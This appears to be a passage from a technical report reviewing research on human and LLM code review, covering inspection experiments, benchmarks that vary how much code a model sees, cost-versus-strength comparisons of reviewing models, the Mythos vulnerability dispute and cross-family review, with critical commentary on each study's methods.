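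### More teams, reviewers and sessions

N-fold inspection, which Martin and Tsai proposed in 1990, takes the opposite approach by having several teams inspect the same requirements document independently. A moderator then pools their findings. In 1992, Schneider, Martin and Tsai reported a test in which nine teams inspected a document with planted faults. Individual teams found a small share of the faults, and that share varied considerably between teams. Their pooled findings included clearly more of the faults.

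Every team read the whole document, so this supports repeating a whole-branch review, not replacing one with narrower reviews. Pooling the written findings may be enough without a meeting, because *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams* cites several studies in which inspection meetings uncovered very few new defects.

Porter, Siy, Toman and Votta got a less encouraging result in a 1997 experiment with professionals working on a commercial product. They randomly assigned each piece of new code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, they also varied whether the code's author fixed the defects the first team found before the second team started. None of these changes significantly affected how many defects the inspections found, but some combinations made the inspections take much longer.

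The total number of defects in a live project is unknown, so the experiment could compare detection rates but couldn't measure recall directly. With only 11 reviewers, it may also have missed a modest effect. A 1998 follow-up analysis by Porter, Siy, Mockus and Votta found that the reviewers, the code and its authors explained much more of the variation in defects found than the structure of the inspection did. For layered review, this suggests that choosing a better reviewer may matter more than adding another pass.

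### Security defects that passed review in Chromium OS

Reviewers in these studies knew that their task was to find defects, but everyday review has other purposes too. Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* cites research in which most review comments concerned style, minor improvements and questions about intent.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied everyday code review in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, in 2021. They compared 516 reviews that had identified a security defect with 374 that had missed one. They collected the two groups separately, so their data can show how the reviews differed but not how often reviewers missed security defects.

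The two groups contained significantly different types of security defect. Reviews were more likely to catch the defect if they took longer, if the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work, or if the change was a bug fix. They were less likely to catch it if the change touched more directories, if the file had many earlier commits, or if the developer had taken part in many reviews. A statistical model based on these and a few other attributes separated the two groups with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

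The result for directories suggests a disadvantage of whole-branch review, since a branch usually touches more directories than any one of its tasks. But splitting a change wouldn't necessarily make its defects easier to find. Changes that touch many directories may contain harder defects, and splitting a change could hide a defect if the evidence for it lies in two places. Paul and colleagues observed existing reviews and did not assign the same change to readers in different forms, so they can't tell whether the number of directories or the difficulty of the defects explains the result.

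### From people to language models

Monperrus argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review, partly because they can check every commit without fatigue. Some of the results from human reviewers probably depend on limited time and patience. In Dunsmore's second experiment, 29 students complained that writing summaries took too long. A model can write them for the price of the tokens, and can look up every method that a change calls. But even without fatigue, a model may overlook things in a long input, and studies of people can't show how often.

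Models also bring different knowledge to the task. Java's `after` method is publicly documented, so a model that has learned how it behaves may recognise the reservation defect almost at once, without being given the evidence from the Java library. It would still need the repository to learn what the team's own classes do, so the students' results are probably a better guide to defects that depend on a project's own code than to those that depend on well-known libraries.

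The problem with looking back may carry over more directly. A per-change reviewer working through tasks in order is much like the students who inspected a method and then missed the faulty call to it. Vincent's task reviewers may look up earlier code only if they can name a concrete risk. Dunsmore's parameter question suggests an improvement that would take little extra work, which is to ask about particular relationships, such as whether each call's arguments match the method's definition.

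N-fold inspection transfers least well to AI reviewers. Its human teams had different experience and blind spots, whereas the estimation study described earlier suggests that several runs of one model tend to repeat the same errors. Nine runs of one AI reviewer would therefore probably add less than nine human teams did. Monperrus himself lists correlated failures between agents as an open research question.

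## Benchmarks and trials that change how much code the model sees

Researchers can test what a wider view adds to a review by showing one model the same change with different amounts of surrounding code. Using the same model throughout separates the effect of scope from the effect of model strength, and each session starts with no memory of the last. The same test is hard to run with human reviewers because they remember the change from their first reading.

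The results conflict. In one benchmark, all eight models scored best when they saw the least code. In a study of costly faults at a video company, showing the model extra code raised the share of faults found from 24% to 39%. Much of the conflict seems to come from which code the researchers added and how they scored the reviews.

### A benchmark where less code scored better

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests from 65 open-source repositories and used the comments of their human reviewers as the answer key. He tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests, in three settings:

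| Setting | What the model received | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | The diff, a short AI-written summary of it and basic facts such as the title | 2,000 |
| File content | The same, plus excerpts from the changed files and notes on how behaviour carries over between files | 2,200 |
| Full context | The same, plus outlines of the tests | 2,500 |

The instructions asked for four to six issues per pull request. GPT-5.2 then judged each comment. It counted a comment as confirmed if a human had raised the same issue, plausible if the comment was correct but no human had made it, and fabricated if it described code or a bug that didn't exist. Kumar combined the results into one score between 0 and 1:

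score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × similarity to the human comments + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess of plausible comments

| Model | Issues found, diff only | Score, diff only | Score, file content | Score, full context | Fabricated comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 34.6% |
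| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 35.3% |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 41.7% |

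Given only the diff, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues. (The abstract gives 15% as the lower end, but no model in the results table scored that low.) The table follows Kumar's ranking, in which the first four models are statistically indistinguishable. Their order means little, since a plain average of the three scores would put Sonnet first and Haiku fourth.

He also sorted the pull requests by where the evidence for an issue is. A direct issue is visible in the changed lines, such as code that handles a positive error value but not the negative one. Finding a contextual issue requires reading unchanged code in the same file. A latent issue is in other files that depend on the changed ones. In this report's terms, direct issues are local defects, while contextual and latent issues are both contextual defects.

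Adding file content lowered Sonnet's score on contextual issues from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10, although Kumar had expected it to help. Their scores on direct issues barely changed. He attributes the drops to diluted attention, meaning the models lose track of the changed lines when other code surrounds them, and he advises teams to give reviewers only the diff.

### What that result can support

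That advice goes well beyond the experiment, which tests a small fixed excerpt against a slightly larger one. Kumar compares his full-context setting to a reviewer with the whole repository open, but 2,500 tokens would not hold one long source file, and the models couldn't open anything else.

Even the diff was often incomplete. The program that built the prompts limited it to 800 to 1,200 tokens and four files, but half of the 350 pull requests changed at least six files. For those, every setting left out at least two changed files, so no model could find issues in those files.

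The token limits also suggest a simpler explanation for the drop, that the models may have seen less of the change. The excerpts from changed files take up 400 to 800 tokens, yet the total grows by only 200 between the first two settings, so something else must have shrunk. That was most likely the diff, because its allowance varies by 400 tokens. Kumar has published the prompts, so anyone could check this by counting the diff lines in each setting.

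It also looks odd that Sonnet, given only the diff, scored higher on contextual issues (0.22) than on direct ones (0.18), although the diff supposedly lacks the evidence for contextual issues. The sorting into direct and contextual issues relied on whether human comments pointed at changed lines, but reviewers don't necessarily attach their comments where the evidence is.

A lower score also doesn't have to mean that the model found fewer issues. Kumar reports detection rates only for the diff-only setting, so the lower scores in the other settings could come partly from false claims, or even from correct ones. If a model uses the extra code to find a real problem that no human mentioned, it gets no credit for recall, and it loses points if too many of its comments are of this kind.

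Kumar calls the decline monotonic, meaning that each addition lowers the score, but both Mistral models scored higher with full context than with file content. All eight models scored lower with full context than with the diff alone, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores from a second judge, Sonnet 4.6, put the settings in the same order, though only for GPT-4o-mini's comments on ten pull requests.

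*SWE-PRBench* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and only one of its 350 pull requests is a security fix. Its results are a reason not to paste extra material into a small prompt automatically, but they provide almost no evidence about security review or about a reviewer that can open files.

### Adding code that the change depends on

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a better answer key in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*. Working with the video company Kuaishou, they took their cases from reports of faults that had cost the company money. They traced each fault to the merge request (pull request) that introduced it, and tested whether a model reviewing that request would have reported the fault. All the code was C++, from four repositories. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 45 cases.

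A program analysed the code and selected what the model would see. The figures below are averages over three runs of Llama 3.1 405B, counting every comment it made:

| What the model saw | Faults found | False alarms among comments |
|---|---|---|
| The diff | 23.7% | 96.7% |
| The function containing the change | 31.9% | 97.0% |
| Code that follows the variables being assigned | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| The same, plus the values used and the signatures of called functions | 39.3% | 94.5% |

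A signature is a function's name and inputs, so in the last row the model gets some information about code elsewhere. The average rises from about 11 faults in the first row to about 18 in the last. At least 94% of the unfiltered comments were wrong or irrelevant, so nobody would want to read them. But when Lu and colleagues used three reviewers and filtered their comments, the extra code still helped. The reviewers found 5 of the 45 faults with the diff alone and 9 with either of the two widest selections.

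Lu and colleagues suspect that the widest selection of code distracted the model, because the model did slightly worse with it than with the next widest on a measure combining recall and false alarms. The evidence for this is weak, since the model found one more fault on average with the widest selection before filtering, and the same number with either selection after filtering.

A larger experiment tested several kinds of extra code separately on 1,438 changes to programs written in Go (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*). DeepSeek-V3 wrote a list of comments on each change, and a second model edited the code in response to each comment. The list succeeded if at least one edit exactly matched what the human developer eventually did. This test is strict, and even the original human comments passed it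 only 36.1% of the time.

| Code added to the diff | Lines added | Comments per list | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| Random passages from files in the same commit | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0% |
| The enclosing function | 67 | 3.7 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses of the names in the change | 81 | 3.7 | 23.7% |
| Similar code from files in the same commit | 83 | 3.9 | 24.0% |
| Enclosing function and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6% |
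| All three kinds | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9% |

The best combination gained 3.8 percentage points, but random passages of the same total length gained 1.2, so careful selection can't account for the whole gain. The model also wrote more comments when it saw more code, which gave it more chances to succeed.

Another result from Sun and colleagues helps separate the effect of extra code from the effect of longer comment lists. They put the comments from the best combination ahead of those written without extra code, and scored only the first three on each list. The success rate was 24.3% with 3.0 comments per list, which is 2.5 points higher than the plain diff's rate with 3.1 comments. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore doesn't depend on longer lists.

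Distraction also appears in this study, on a small scale. In one change, a function call in the code for encrypted connections passed the value "http" instead of "tls". The model reported the mistake when it was given the enclosing function and similar code, probably because a parallel passage correctly paired "http" with another function. When Sun and colleagues added definitions and uses, the model no longer reported it.

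Overall, adding this third kind of code reduced the number of successes by about ten across the 1,438 cases. With a shorter prompt, though, all three kinds together worked best, so the ideal amount of code seems to depend on the prompt. The model also succeeded with the plain diff in some cases where it failed with the best combination, and pooling the outputs from both raised the success rate to 28.0%.

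### Explaining what the change is for

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared surrounding code with two kinds of written context, the issue (the bug report or request that prompted the change) and the pull request's description. They tested eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 on 1,080 changes.

In one task, Hu and colleagues had the models judge whether a change was good enough. Projects had merged half the changes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four commercial models averaged 28% from the diff alone, 42% with the surrounding function or class before and after the change, and 50% with the issue and the description. Hu and colleagues conclude that text such as the issue and the description helps most.

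But 50% is no better than chance. The text stopped the models from being wrong more often than chance, but it didn't enable them to tell good changes from bad ones. The published averages imply that, with the text, these models gave the same answer for roughly nine in ten changes, whether or not the project had merged them.

The other task gives better evidence. Each model received a passage that a human reviewer had criticised and had to find the line the criticism was about. The commercial models' first guess was right 16.4% of the time with the diff alone, 18.9% with the issue text added and 16.0% with the surrounding code added. Four open models fell from 20.1% with the diff alone to 19.8% with the issue text and 18.7% with the code.

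Stating the purpose of a change helped some models a little, and the nearest code did not improve the first guess for either group. Kuaishou's data and the Go study did show gains from including the enclosing function, but in the line-finding task the model is told at the start that something is wrong in a short passage. Surrounding code may help more with detecting a problem than with locating it.

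### Letting the model fetch its own context

In all these experiments, a researcher or a program chose the extra code in advance, but coding agents can choose it themselves. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages.

Their answer key began with 391 issues from human comments. Six models then reviewed the same pull requests, and 80 engineers checked the results, which added 1,114 valid issues. Human comments alone would have missed about three-quarters of the final list, which is a serious problem for any benchmark that relies on them, including *SWE-PRBench*.

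The engineers also noted what a reviewer needs to see to raise each issue. For 754 issues, the diff was enough. Another 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed other files or the pull request's title and description. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of five models tested:

| How the model got extra code | Recall, diff issues | Recall, file issues | Recall, repository issues | Precision overall |
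|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra code | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Three passages with matching words | 46.7% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 8.8% |
| Three passages with similar meaning | 46.8% | 38.0% | 40.8% | 8.0% |
| Agent opening files itself | 12.0% | 16.8% | 13.8% | 39.9% |

Automatic search made almost no difference. When Sonnet received passages with matching words, its F1 (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 14.5 to 14.6, and no model's F1 changed by more than 0.7 points. These figures, like the precision of 8.8% above, correct an apparent error in Zhang and colleagues' main results table, which appears to attach the wrong model names to this method. Zhang and colleagues report a 31% fall in Sonnet's F1, but their separate table of recall by type of issue matches the overall figures only if the names are reassigned.

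The agent results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents become absorbed in other files and overlook obvious problems in the diff. A simpler explanation is that the agents made fewer comments. Based on the published rates, Sonnet made about 7,400 comments without extra code and only about 380 as an agent. Even if all 380 had been right and none had repeated another, it would have found only about a quarter of the 1,505 issues.

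A team would probably prefer the agent's two comments per pull request, 40% of them correct, to 37 comments, 9% of them correct. But the comparison can't show whether the agent missed the other issues or found them but didn't report them. Testing that would require both reviewers to file the same number of comments.

With some models, the agents did relatively better on issues that require more than the diff. DeepSeek found 4.3% of the diff issues and 8.0% of the repository issues, whereas GLM-4.7 found 6.5% and 4.4%. The pattern is only suggestive, because the counts are small (8.0% of 233 is about 19 issues) and the two published tables give different figures for Sonnet's overall recall as an agent.

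Another strange result is that Sonnet found 39% of the repository issues without seeing the repository. Every setting included the pull request's title and description, which would have been enough to find some of them. All five tested models had also helped write the answer key, so they may have been repeating earlier guesses that the engineers had confirmed. High recall on issues labelled this way doesn't prove that a narrow reviewer can do without the repository.

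### One much wider reading

These experiments add at most a few hundred lines, except where an agent can search. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's o3 far more code in an audit of ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel. Heelan used the model through its ordinary interface, without tools. Upwind's *Linux Kernel SMB 0-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 Uncovered Using ChatGPT o3* reports that the input was roughly 12,000 lines and contained the code for every command the server accepts.

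The model reported a previously unknown security flaw. Heelan explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the server frees an object in memory when a client logs off, even though another thread can still reach it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, that thread may be setting up a second connection to the same session, which happens in a different function. A reviewer who saw only the logoff code would have had to guess that something else was still using the object.

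This was an audit of existing code, not a review of a change, and one discovery can't show how often a model reading that much code misses such flaws. But it shows that a model from early 2025 could connect two distant pieces of code in a very long input, so distraction is not a fixed limit that sets in after a few thousand tokens.

### When more code helps

On balance, more code helps when it is specifically connected to the change. The best results came from following the variables in a change or comparing the change with similar code from the same commit. Passages picked by a search engine made little difference. The clearest losses came with a tiny prompt, where the added material probably displaced part of the diff. Extra code does distract the model somewhat, but in the Go study the useful code helped more than the distraction hurt.

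None of the benchmarks tested a top-tier model from late 2026. The newest models tested were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and several others were much older. Stronger models may cope better with irrelevant code, in which case these results understate the value of wide scope. They may also be better at inferring from a diff what the rest of the program does, which would reduce the benefit of showing them more code.

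### Why cross-change defects are missing

None of these studies measures how well models find defects that span several changes, where a whole-branch review should have its greatest advantage. Each study takes one change, whether a short passage or a full pull request, and varies the surrounding code that the model sees. A pull request can contain several commits, so the data may include some of these defects, but nobody labelled them.

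The categories in *AACR-Bench* come closest, but they record how much code a reviewer needs, not whether that code is also new. The benchmark would put the cached invoice page in the same category whether the cache had been in the program for years (a contextual defect) or had been added by an earlier task on the same branch (a cross-change defect).

A test for cross-change defects could adapt a case from the Go study, in which a developer added two helper functions to different files, one to create a build and the other to delete it. The creation function used a newer version of an interface than the deletion function did. The deletion code looked fine on its own, and the model missed the mismatch until it was also given the creation code. But both functions were in one commit, so a per-change reviewer with the full diff would have seen both. The test would put them in two separate tasks.

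Answer keys also tend to leave out these defects because of how researchers build them. Human reviewers usually comment on one pull request at a time, so their comments may never mention a problem that spans two, and a model that reports it then gets no credit. Fault reports can include such problems, because a production failure can come from any combination of changes. But Lu and colleagues traced each fault to the merge request that introduced it, and no single merge request introduces a fault that arises from two together.

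## Comparisons of cheaper and stronger reviewing models

Most published comparisons give each model one pull request at a time, so they measure what a stronger model adds when each review covers a single change, which is the first bracket in the sum given at the start. The size of the gain depends heavily on which models a team compares and how much effort it allows the cheaper one.

### Ten models on the same pull requests

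The most useful comparison comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the pull requests, while the other half were merged with the bug and fixed afterwards.

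Every model reviewed the code in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, with the same instructions and access to the whole repository. Three models then decided by majority vote whether any of a reviewer's five most serious findings matched the known bug. Two of these judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the ten reviewers. The last three columns in the table below are averages of the two halves.

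| Model | Bugs people caught | Bugs that escaped | Bug named in first finding | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 37% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 36% | 2.4 | $2.10 |
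| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 36% | 2.5 | $1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 30% | 3.1 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 25% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Over both halves, OpenAI's more expensive model, Sol, found almost no more bugs than Luna (57% versus 56%), and Luna cost about a third as much. Anthropic's Opus 5 found 72% and Sonnet 5 found 55%, but Opus 5 cost roughly twice as much. Haiku 4.5 did far worse than either Anthropic model, but it is older and ran without extra reasoning. The test did not include Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't cover the top tier as of late 2026.

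Opus 5 leads partly because it reports more findings, about six per review compared with about three for most of the other models. When only the first finding is counted, its lead over Luna shrinks from 16 points to about 5. When Yang and colleagues asked for more comprehensive reviews, Sol's recall rose from 57% to 63% at a slightly lower cost while Opus 5's did not improve, which closed about 40% of the gap between them.

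Reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers, matters at least as much as model tier. Luna's score rose from about 36% at low effort to 57% at maximum effort, at 23 times the cost. The description "a cheap reviewer" is therefore vague unless it includes the effort setting.

The benchmark has no precision figures. It has one known bug per pull request, so a finding that doesn't match that bug may be a false alarm or a real problem that nobody recorded. Opus 5's longer reports could contain more of either.

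The records of the agents' actions show that strength helps in recognising a bug once its file is open. Among the six large models, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug, 80.2% reported something about that file, and 56.2% identified the bug itself. For Opus 5, the last two figures were 91.9% and 75%. When the weaker reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but, like Dunsmore's students, didn't recognise the evidence in front of them, so giving them access to more files would not have fixed most of their misses.

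Some misses didn't depend on tier or maker. In one task from the Selenium project, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description stated what the condition was supposed to do. Yang and colleagues also ran four of the stronger models on 800 tasks from two large private repositories, and recall fell by up to 25.5%. In those repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source set, but this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the drop.

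### More effort from a cheap model

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared models on audits of existing code instead of reviews of changes. They took 20 repositories as they stood in January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Each model audited the same 740 portions of code and could open the rest of the repository.

| Model and effort | Recall | Precision | Cost of the full audit |
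|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | 7.0% | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 13.0% | 6.9% | $55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | $678 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |

Sol finds clearly more than Luna at the same effort setting, but Luna at the highest setting tested here matches Sol at medium for a fifth of the price. Across all the models, recall rose almost proportionally with the number of findings (a correlation of 0.94), while precision barely changed. The stronger model mostly added more findings of about the same quality.

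The precision figures look very low because a real bug that the maintainers didn't fix within 18 months counts as a wrong report. A separate panel of models, which agreed well with a human grader, judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. By that measure, most models were right 89–95% of the time, but Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 were right only 64–73% of the time. Sonnet's audit cost $421, so a higher price didn't mean fewer false alarms.

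### Haiku against Sonnet, and security against logic

Tests on slightly older models make the middle tier look like poor value. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 nearly tied in *SWE-PRBench*. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), Haiku 4.5 had higher recall than GPT-5.2 (63% against 56%) but lower precision (58% against 62%).

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models with the same prompt on 150 code changes, 100 with planted bugs and 50 from real bug-fix pull requests. Haiku 4.5 found 29% of the bugs with 49% precision, at $0.003 per review. Sonnet 4.6 found 25% with 56% precision, at $0.010. On a separate set of 50 pull requests, Haiku's recall was nearly double Sonnet's (41% against 22%) because Haiku filed twice as many reports. One of the paper's authors works for VibeOps, which sells code review and supplied the prompt.

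This is one of the few comparisons that separate security flaws from logic errors. All five models found about 70% of the security flaws, while their recall on logic errors ranged from 13% to 24%. The planted security flaws were textbook cases such as SQL injection, where a visitor's input becomes part of a database command, and the diffs had a median length of five lines. The result therefore doesn't show that any cheap model would catch a flaw such as an ownership check missing from an old route. The logic category probably also contains most of the real pull requests, on which every model did badly.

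Those real cases are doubtful. The best F1 score on them was 0.066, while the same model scored 0.847 on planted bugs. Kumar and colleagues marked the bug locations automatically from the lines each fix changed, and they don't mention reversing the fixes. If the fixes weren't reversed, the model saw each bug being removed, and a good reviewer would have nothing to report.

### Tests by companies that sell code review

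CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer built on other companies' models. Its *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), published the day after OpenAI began releasing that model, counts the labelled bugs a model catches through findings a developer can act on. Astra caught about 4% more than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Opus 5. On a subset of harder reviews involving several files, the gains were 20% and 33%.

These gains are relative, so if Sol caught half the bugs, Astra's 4% gain would raise that to 52%, and its 20% gain on the harder reviews would raise it to 60%. Astra's list price at the time was two and a half times Sol's. The larger gain is the best sign so far that a top-tier model is worth its price for finding contextual defects, though CodeRabbit calls the result early and directional. Like the benchmarks on scope, it doesn't measure cross-change defects separately.

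CodeRabbit's figures also imply that Sol caught about 17% more than Opus 5, but in Yang and colleagues' benchmark Opus 5 caught about 25% more than Sol. The two tests used different code, tools and scoring, any of which could reverse the order, so a published ranking may not hold in a team's own setup.

Augment, another vendor, compared finished products. Utture (2025), in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, reports results on 50 pull requests, in a post updated in June 2026:

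| Product | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Augment Code Review (GPT-5.2) | 65% | 55% |
| Cursor Bugbot | 60% | 41% |
| Greptile | 45% | 45% |
| Codex Code Review | 68% | 29% |
| CodeRabbit | 36% | 43% |
| Claude Code | 23% | 51% |
| GitHub Copilot | 20% | 34% |

Utture leads the engineering of the winning product. He also revised the answer key, partly by checking it against the tools' own output. Each product combines a model with its own search, prompts and filters, so the table can't show how much of any difference comes from the model. He may be right to credit Augment's lead mainly to how it finds relevant code, but nobody tested this by running the other products' models inside Augment's tool.

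The 50 pull requests came from an earlier test by Greptile, in which its own product scored the 82% mentioned at the start. On the same pull requests, Greptile's recall was 45% in Augment's test and 36% in Tenki's *Benchmarking AI code reviewers*, where Tenki came first with 69%. The answer keys and product versions differed, but the pattern fits the title of *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, by DeepSource, which is also a competitor.

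Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* describes a larger test with a more reliable list of known issues. Qodo planted 580 issues in 100 real pull requests, had people validate them and ran every product on the same code. Its own product came first, with an F1 of 60.1%. The issues include breaches of project coding rules as well as bugs, so the score doesn't measure bug detection alone. Qodo says the test can't show which underlying model is best.

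### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

In April 2026, a dispute over security flaws raised the question of how much a reviewing model's strength matters. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Anthropic gave access first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers.

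Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort works at AISLE, which sells a vulnerability-finding system that runs on many models. AISLE therefore benefits if buyers believe the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic has the opposite interest.

He gave eight models the flawed FreeBSD function on its own, explained its role and told them that a length value came from a network packet. All eight saw that the function could copy more data into a buffer than it could hold, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. But only one of the eight fully reconstructed the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how very large numbers wrap around, and another declared the code robust.

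Recognising a flaw in a chosen function is much easier than finding it in a repository. A model searching a repository has to pick out the function from many thousands, work out for itself that the length value comes from an attacker, and avoid flagging safe functions. Fort acknowledges that his tests were not searches of that kind.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the fix. Fort ran six models three times on each version of the function. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. Three of them flagged the fixed code every time, so their correct answers on the flawed code were no evidence that they could tell the two versions apart. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

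False alarms matter more as a search gets wider. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model always catches it but also flags 10% of safe functions. It would raise about 101 alarms per 1,000 functions, 100 of them false. A test that used only flawed functions would not reveal these false alarms. Fixed code resembles flawed code more closely than ordinary code does, so the small models' false-alarm rate on ordinary functions is probably lower than Fort's 12 in 18 on fixed code.

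Results without hints are less clear. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test in which Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning tools, pointed models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the right files without telling them what to look for. It interprets the outcome as a failure even for those models. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in tests by the security firm Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The two results conflict for Opus 4.6, perhaps because the tests gave different amounts of help.

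AISLE answered the main objection with a simple scanner that runs small models over a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. For OpenBSD, it reports only candidates.

AISLE can conclude that finding a simple memory error doesn't require a top-tier model if a program feeds the code to a cheap model piece by piece and something else checks what the model flags, but not that small models would have found everything Mythos found. Anthropic can point to subtle flaws that most small models miss even when given the relevant function, but it hasn't shown that only Mythos could find them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* treats exploiting flaws as a separate skill from discovering them, and code review needs only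 discovery.

A per-change review is somewhat like Fort's test, since both give the model a small piece of code. But Fort picked his function because it was flawed, while most changes contain no such flaw. Cheap security passes on each change look reasonable for finding simple flaws, provided the team budgets for checking the findings.

### Does the reviewer need to come from another family?

Monperrus warns that a model reviewing code may miss the same vulnerabilities that models in its family tend to write. If so, a team should use models from different makers to write and review its code. This is hard to test because models from different makers also differ in strength.

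*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to submit a final program. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests and the cost per task.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
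|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6%, $0.19 | 89.7%, $0.44 | 84.5%, $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4%, $0.23 | 91.4%, $0.39 | 82.8%, $0.38 |

LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) highlighted the cost increase from $0.19 to $0.44 when Claude reviews Codex's work. Claude repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Having Claude write the program without review cost about half as much as having it review Codex's draft, and slightly more of the programs passed.

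The results fit a difference in strength better than a difference in model family. Claude, the stronger model, improved Codex's work, but Codex's review made Claude's work worse, even though it also came from a different family. Codex also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own work, and Claude's review beat that by only six tasks out of 116. At least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the answer.

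The damage also depends on whether the reviewer can rewrite the code. A reviewer that only reports findings can't break a working program directly, but an implementer that acts on a false finding can. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found across five models that reviewers often reject correct code for supposedly not meeting its requirements.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers that only report errors. They checked 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6 (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh Opus sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's strength and not from mixing model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight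 model, did no better than Opus overall and did worse on the code modules. Song acknowledges that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can verify them.

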